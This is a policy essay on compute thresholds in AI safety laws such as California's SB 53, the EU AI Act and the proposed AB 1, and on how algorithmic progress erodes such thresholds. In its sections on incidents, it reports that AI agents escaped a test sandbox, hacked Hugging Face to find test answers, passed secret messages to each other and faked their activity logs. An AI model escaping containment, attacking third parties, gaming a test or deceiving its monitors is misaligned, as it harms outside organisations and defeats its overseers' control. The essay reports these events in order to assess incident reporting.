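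In May 2025, Epoch AI made a similar projection by extending recent trends, expecting about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The Epoch estimate that CSIS cites was only three as of May 2026, so growth at the top seems to have been slower than Epoch expected. Kumar and Manning's forecast has two years left to run, but growth would now have to accelerate sharply to meet it. To get from three models in May 2026 to 45 at the end of 2028, the low end of their range, the count above 10^26 would have to double about every eight months. The count above 10^25 would have to double about once a year to get from about 18 to 103.

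Even the present count is uncertain. Epoch had listed more than 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025, but the total a year later was 18. The number of models already trained can't fall, so the two figures must reflect different selections of models or revised estimates. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from hardware, prices and test scores.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload predictable. But a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals had done, possibly in secret, and models would drop out of coverage as the largest runs grew, however capable those models were. SB 1047, as introduced, addressed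 the same problem differently by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Coverage would then have depended on capability rather than relative compute, but a developer would have needed to predict test scores to know whether the law applied.

### Who can change it

Most drafters expected their number to go out of date and gave somebody the power to replace it.

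| Rule | Who can, or could, change the number | Procedure | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Secretary of Commerce | New technical definitions, with regular updates | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states object | 10^25 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | California's Government Operations Agency | Regulation from January 1, 2027 | 10^26 |
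| SB 53, July 2025 draft | California's Attorney General | Regulation by January 1, 2027, then yearly | 10^26 |
| SB 53 as signed | California's Legislature | New law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | 10^26 |

The European Commission has the widest powers. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it writes itself within limits set by the original law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The AI Act requires the Commission to use this power when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

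The Commission can also designate a single model below the 10^25 threshold without changing the number. It considers the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a wide reach. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it may have missed, and companies above the threshold can argue that their model doesn't belong there. The EU can therefore correct both missed models and false alarms one at a time. However, someone has to notice a missed model first, and its developer has no duty to give notice of a training run below 10^25.

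In the expert report that Newsom commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues cited these European provisions as an example. They agreed that a single metric is inadequate, and pointed to the scientific panel as a way to catch models that a fixed number would miss. California's Legislature chose a different approach.

The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025), describes a version of the bill that still let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. The 10^26 definition would have applied until January 1, 2027, when the Attorney General's regulation would have replaced it. The Attorney General could have updated the definition to keep up with the leading companies, but could not have extended it to poorer developers or ones well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the only permitted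 response was a report to the Legislature with a proposal.

The Legislature had removed this power by September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among several amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the Legislature changed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Companies had reason to dislike this power in particular, because the official who could sue them would also have decided each year which of them the law covered.

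The same round of amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, and narrowed the role of the compute threshold. In the July draft, training a single model above 10^26 made a company a large developer, and the duties then applied to its foundation models in general, though it could leave some out if it explained why. The September version covers only models above 10^26. A leading company that trains a dangerous model below the threshold therefore has no duties for that model under SB 53, even though it has the staff and money to test it.

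What remains is a yearly review. The California Department of Technology must tell the Legislature whether SB 53's three central definitions, of a frontier model and of ordinary and large frontier developers, need changing, and in what way. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and it stopped accepting public comments at the start of June 2026. The statute lists five things it has to take into account:

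- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and it must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

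According to the committee's analysis, the department may recommend replacing compute with another measure, such as a capability test. But the last three considerations favor compute, because developers can work it out earlier than test results and outsiders can check it more easily. None of the five considerations covers how many dangerous models a definition would miss. The statute also directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which supports raising the number as training runs grow.

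Only the Legislature can act on the advice, and it may ignore the advice. A lawmaker could defend this arrangement by arguing that which companies the state regulates is a political choice, better made in public by people voters can remove. But changing the threshold this way is slow, because an ordinary California bill needs most of a year to pass and usually takes effect the following January. Even then, the new threshold would differ from the one in New York and Illinois until their legislatures made the same change. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

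### The push for 10^25 in the United States

Two proposals would lower the American threshold to the European one, 10^25. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a federal law with that threshold. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analyzed SB 53, introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026. The bill would lower the state's threshold to the same level, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that goes through the bill's text and endorses it.

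AB 1 grew out of dissatisfaction with SB 53 after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and got into other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover that attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener has called this a mistake. But it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's web page introducing the bill.

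Lowering the compute threshold would do little about that problem. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and a model can break into a company's servers without injuring anyone. AB 1 addresses this separately by widening the definition of an incident and shortening the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The argument for lowering the threshold to 10^25 must therefore depend on the models between the two thresholds.

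By Epoch's estimate for May 2026, the lower threshold would have covered roughly six times as many models. The number of additional companies is smaller, because one developer may have trained several of the models. A new model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which triggers no duties in California today, would fall under AB 1. Its developer would have to assess it for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also reports that the bill would reach more companies and more of the development process.

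The heaviest duties would still depend on company size. AB 1 would assign state-selected evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which it defines by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by revenue as SB 53 does. A startup with a smaller budget could train a model above 10^25, for perhaps $7 million in chip rental on Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, and face only the basic requirements. But the bill both lowers the threshold and makes those requirements stricter. If a crude filter should trigger only light duties, it matters how much a risk assessment costs a company of that size.

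A threshold of 10^25 would also make it easier to comply in both markets, although the EU and California would still count operations differently. It would also make clear, at least for now, that California's threshold is meant to cover models behind the frontier as well as those at it. A threshold that followed the frontier would have risen since 2023. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, a threshold of 10^25 would cover new models trained with a fiftieth as many. The Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it might one day need to deal with models behind the frontier, and AB 1 would begin to do so.

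The bill has strong backing. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author and the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz, who also quotes support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Newsom has become much more supportive of AI regulation since his veto. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. AB 1 and its companion bill SB 27, which would limit the compute developers may use for AI research, would carry out many of these recommendations.

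California's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, three days after the Department of Technology's first report is due, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it passed, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft has not been formally introduced. If Congress instead adopted a 10^25 threshold and left the state laws in force, the department would have to recommend the same figure to California's Legislature, provided it was consistent with SB 53's purposes.

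## Have thresholds given early warning in practice?

No compute threshold is known to have alerted an authority to a dangerous model before the model caused harm. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because most reports required by threshold laws are confidential and a successful warning might never become public. The best-documented incident is still discouraging. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face noticed first. According to state officials, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

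### What the required reports have shown

The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 lasted about a year. After a pilot survey of developers, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finished it. Developers reported to the federal government, and no company's report seems to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether any report led to a check. There may also have been little to report. Nine months after the revocation, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

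In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the companies' notices are confidential. The list alone would not show how early each notice arrived or what the Commission did with it. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about the Hugging Face attack. This is the clearest public sign of the system at work, but the report came after the attack was over.

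California's reports are also closed to the public, because the Legislature exempted incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risk from the state's Public Records Act. The incident form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the copy of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also file incident reports. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous totals, which should provide the first official count.

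Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing on August 10, 2026, that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law's main duties had taken effect seven months earlier.

The documents that SB 53 makes companies publish have been more useful to outsiders. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation, which is not a finding by a court or the state. A published commitment lets outsiders notice a missing safety document, but only once they know that the model exists, which is usually at its release.

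### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable, unreleased model. The models worked as agents, planning and acting by themselves to reach a goal. OpenAI had confined them to an environment whose only internet access was through one service that fetched software.

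The agents found a flaw in that service and used it to get out. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems to look for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Pho's article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

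The dates in the table come from that article, the California Assembly's background paper for the August hearing (*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026), and Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | OpenAI | Mission Local |
| July 9–13 | The agents carry out about 17,600 actions on the internet and get into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and tells local police, without knowing the source | California Assembly; Booth |
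| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an unusually automated attack | The public, but not the source | Booth |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public | Booth |
| August 10 | A state official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report | The public | Mission Local |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their inquiry | The public | Mission Local |

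Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on Codex, its coding platform, but ran tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. A duty to report incidents is little help when the developer hasn't noticed them.

It is still unclear what OpenAI knew before July. METR and Redwood examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged the irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. State law would not have filled these gaps. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

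Other cases came to light afterward, often late and by chance. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into other organizations' systems on three occasions. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site on June 18, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. None of these cases is known to have surfaced through a report triggered by a compute threshold.

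### Why SB 53 did not cover it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He meant the threshold for reporting an incident, which depends mainly on harm. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody stole the models' weights.

The attack resembled the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, since the models escaped OpenAI's control and hacked a company without human oversight. But it fell far short of the law's minimum of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

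Snow's conclusion is easier to dispute for the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody gets hurt, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test, but it may not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking and OpenAI wasn't trying to elicit faked logs.

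The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that an attempt to cheat on a test does not show this. A prosecutor could answer that hundreds of agents had escaped, hidden some of their activity and attacked a company, and that the next target might be a hospital. No court has decided the question. Snow commented roughly two weeks before METR published its findings, but the Office of Emergency Services has not publicly changed its view since.

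A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, and Booth describes the immediate damage as limited. But Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI complained to Booth that the bar for reporting is so high that companies will report "only the most grievous incidents". This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because small incidents are useful as warnings before a large one happens.

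The compute threshold may also have kept the attack out of scope, but this is less clear. SB 53's incident duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no public compute figure shows whether either of OpenAI's models exceeded that threshold. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that, when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. She could have meant the thresholds for compute or for harm. If she meant compute, the estimates that the Carnegie Endowment cited in October 2025 contradict her, since they put an OpenAI model above the threshold.

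Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a December statement that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less compute than that. But he said Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, so his statement is not independent evidence about OpenAI's models.

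The finding probably comes from a review that California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026, though this is unconfirmed. Four outside experts advised the agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California presented the review as a response to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests. Its main recommendations include wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down models. They do not include a new compute threshold, and it is unclear whether the review blames the existing one of 10^26.

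State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident was broader and included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident. However, SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold. If OpenAI's models were below it, the bill probably would not have covered them either.

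New York legislators had also passed a broader version of their law. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says that it would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, but that the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

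### What Europe's law would catch

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but it sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It covers death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that SB 53 lacks.

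A similar incident could still fall outside the European rules if it involved only an unreleased model, because the Act places its duties on companies that put a model on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but a company whose experimental model escaped might argue that it had not put that model on any market. The Commission could reasonably reply that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run, but those guidelines do not bind the courts.

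Whether an incident counts as serious in Europe could also depend on how much harm it causes. On July 20, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company had paused that model. An escape like this might cause no serious harm and so might not count, but an overseer would still learn from it that the developer was having trouble containing its models.

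### A high line, a late duty or a weak authority

The failure in California could have come from a compute threshold that was too high, a duty that came too late or an authority that could not have acted on a report. The public evidence is weakest for the threshold. On Snow's reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack even if SB 53 had used a threshold of 10^25 operations in July 2026 and was otherwise unchanged, because the harm was too small.

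A lower threshold could have helped indirectly if OpenAI's unreleased model used less than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would then have required OpenAI to send California summaries of the risk from using the model internally. If the model used more than 10^26, that duty already applied. In either case, a summary would have warned the state only if OpenAI had recognized the danger and assessed it.

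Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are a clearer example of models that fall outside the rules because of compute alone. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below SB 53's compute threshold. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An overseer would want to know about this weakness, even though it doesn't show that the models could cause a catastrophe.

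The evidence that the duty came too late is much stronger. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and OpenAI announced its role eight days after the attack ended. Under a legal duty to report the attack, OpenAI might have informed the state a little sooner, but that could not have protected Hugging Face. SB 53's transparency report would not have helped either, because it is due at release and one of the models was still unreleased.

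Any useful warning would have had to come from earlier events. If the law had required OpenAI to report the irregular activity of May within 15 days of detecting it, California would have heard by June 15, more than three weeks before the attack began. This assumes that the activity was serious enough to report, which outsiders can't judge. Reuters also linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, and the intrusion in Australia happened in June. These incidents could also have given warning, but the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI may have discovered them much later.

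A duty to report such early signs would also produce more false alarms. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If every developer reported every such case, the Office of Emergency Services would have to work out which ones mattered. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out SB 53, lists this sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system. It also calls for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents.

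Even an early report might have changed little, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test or order a developer to secure one. The state can still go to court, and in November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He did not need a report under SB 53 to sue, but the lawsuit came four months after the attack.

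Europe had fixed some of these problems on paper by setting a lower threshold and requiring notice at the planning stage. If Bastians and Herbosch are right that the attack was reportable, at least one of the models involved belonged in the systemic risk category. No public evidence shows that the AI Office raised concerns about OpenAI's tests before July, and it would not have learned of the flaw in the test environment from a notice about compute. The Commission could not restrict a model or fine its developer until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack.

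OpenAI made the most drastic response to the year's incidents. By the end of September, it had announced a pause in training its most advanced models after finding that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways.

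## How fast do better algorithms make a fixed threshold out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same training compute, such as designing better networks, choosing cleaner data and balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. A fixed threshold in law doesn't adjust for these gains. Training with 10^26 operations today produces a far more capable model than it would have in 2023, and matching the 2023 model takes far less compute. The rate of improvement is uncertain, with central estimates ranging from about twofold to about ninefold a year. Even the low estimates would make a threshold out of date within a few years if its purpose is to catch a particular ability.

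### The drift formula

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, grows by a factor of g each year. A capability that once took C operations then takes, after t years,

C / g^t

If g is 3, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If g is 6, the same fall takes about 1.3 years.

The 10^26-operation threshold in the October 2023 executive order was aimed at a model that did not exist yet. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to build that model at later dates.

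| Date | Years since the order | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 2026 (SB 53's main duties begin) | 2.2 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 3.1 | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| January 2028 (Illinois's central duties begin) | 4.2 | 1 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^22 |

On these figures, California's threshold was already too high by a factor of 11 to 49 on the day its main duties took effect, if the aim was to catch the model that the order's drafters had in mind. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, the chip rental to train that model would now cost about $2 million at the slower rate and less than $300,000 at the faster one. The compute needed to train it would have fallen below the European threshold in early 2025 if g is 6 and in late 2025 if g is 3. Lowering California's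 threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, would make up for a tenfold fall in the compute needed, but after more than three years the fall is already larger than that at either rate.

The formula leaves a lot out. It treats g as constant from year to year and the same for a run of 10^23 operations as for one of 10^26. It also treats g as equal for every ability, although a new method may help a model write code much more than it helps with chemistry. It assumes that every developer has the newest methods as soon as anyone finds them, but the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. And the compute needed for a given ability can't fall forever, because there is presumably some amount below which no method can produce it.

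### Estimating the rate

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of g.

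The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of models. They concluded that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year. But newer models have also tended to use more compute, so gains from scale are easily mistaken for gains from algorithms. Correcting for this might cut the total about tenfold, according to a 2025 critique by Whitfill that Gundlach and colleagues cite. That would lower the yearly rate to about twofold.

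A newer estimate is much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with the problem that a standard test, or benchmark, is informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. On this scale the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, gets 2.65. They then assumed that

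capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute, b is the quality of its methods, and the logarithm is the natural one. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share their methods and data but differ in compute, so the differences between their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

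g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer a lot. The original LLaMA models imply a g of about 5, and Llama 2 about 4. Llama 3.1 implies about 20, because its larger versions outscored its smaller ones by less than in the other generations, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Each generation contributes only four models. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, so their overall range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

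Both ends of that range are hard to believe. If g were 20, the model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would now take about 10^22, roughly half the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 began to get arithmetic right. The low end is doubtful because many small models now outperform large, older ones.

| Estimate | g per year | Time for a tenfold fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 estimate, with Whitfill's correction | about 2 | 3.3 years |
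| 2012–2023 estimate | about 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, following the most capable models | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Ho and colleagues, following the models with the best methods | 9 (range 3 to 40) | 1 year (7 months to 2.1 years) |

The higher estimates also include gains from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. These models pushed the capability scale upward from late 2024, and the formula for b can't separate those gains from the effects of better training. Ho and colleagues did exclude models trained on the output of a larger model, since those have a hidden source of compute.

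The rate may not be steady either. In the same data, the capability of the best models grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The method used to detect this acceleration also falsely detected one in 38 percent of simulations that had none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Both findings are about capability, which also rises when developers spend more on compute, so neither can be used directly as a higher g in the formula.

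### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold figure to individual inventions, but at small scale they could not account for most of the gain. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested were worth a factor of 7.9 together, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Other innovations that they took from published research added less than another factor of 10. In small training runs, eleven years of progress therefore reduced the compute needed by less than 100-fold.

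They found the missing progress in two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The first is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. At the scale of the largest runs of 2017, the projected saving is about 77-fold. The second change came in 2022, when researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, a mistake that wastes more compute as runs get larger. The two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

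*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion. Some of its statistical models let new methods change how steeply performance improves with compute, and this kind of progress looked negligible. Direct experiments are better evidence than a fit to historical data in which compute and methods improved together. But the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the results at large scale are long extrapolations. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the case for scale-dependence by calling it conclusive. Both of the big changes also came before the executive order, so the experiments can't show whether the methods developers have found since 2023 favor large runs in the same way.

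If algorithmic savings grow with the size of the run, the simple formula misses that each new method saves less than the one before. For example, suppose a hypothetical method halves the compute for a run of 10^22 operations, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. On a run of 10^26 operations it saves a factor of 32, so a developer can match the old result with about 3 × 10^24. A second method with the same pattern would apply to this smaller run and save a factor of only about 11, and a third would save a factor of about 5.

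The compute needed for a given capability would then drop below the thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 about as fast as the formula predicts, because the savings at that scale are large. The capability would take longer than the formula predicts to come within reach of a university laboratory or a hobbyist. Dangerous abilities would therefore stay in the hands of well-funded companies for longer, but this does little to help a legislator who has to choose a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26.

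The same appendix describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who have enough compute to use them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms, for instance from AI systems that do AI research, would not produce a large jump in capability until developers had also acquired more chips.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar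 Digital, 2026) puts the plausible speedup at four to ten times and says that measures of capability have not accelerated as much.

Multiplying g by seven would be a mistake, because extra compute also lowers loss. An outsider would need to know how much compute each model took before crediting the fall to better algorithms. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, on this account, a model code-named Spud combined two years of research, and the company could then scale up quickly because it had plenty of unused room to do so. If that is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and the fair comparison is with the average over the slow and fast years together. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

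Loss also does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability. OpenAI's data are good evidence that progress comes in bursts. A law that assumed a steady g of 3 or 6 could be badly wrong over any given two years, about the time California took to turn the executive order's number into duties on companies.

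### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct evidence that the American threshold has gone out of date comes from Anthropic, a company that builds leading models. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's publication with loss figures of his own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years.

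A rough calculation supports that last point. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a Claude model below 10^26 had at most five times as much compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.27 to a model's score. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be at least as capable as GPT-5, which came out in 2025 and scores 1.05 higher than GPT-4. Extra training compute would therefore explain at most about a quarter of the improvement. Better methods, including longer reasoning before answering, would explain the rest.

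Kaplan did not name the models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from the next day, notes that Anthropic later clarified on social media that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This makes the disclosure more striking, because those stages have grown a great deal. It remains unclear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which the European Commission counts, and how Anthropic counts a new model that continues the training of an old one.

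Outsiders can only estimate how much compute was used to train a model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that several of the Opus models released as versions 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the threshold, while the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded it. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models and now has to explain why the real figure may have been a quarter of that. An error that large would change whether SB 53 appears to cover a model, so a state official relying on public estimates could easily have misclassified these models.

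At least one published figure for the industry's leading models is much higher. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers. The article puts leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold and at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. Both figures could be right, since Kaplan was describing most of one company's releases, and the largest Claude model may be well above 10^26. Other developers may also use more compute or use it less efficiently. But Epoch AI counted only three models above 10^26 as of May 2026, and estimates of Anthropic's compute have turned out too high, so 10^27 probably describes the few largest runs better than it describes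 a typical leading model.

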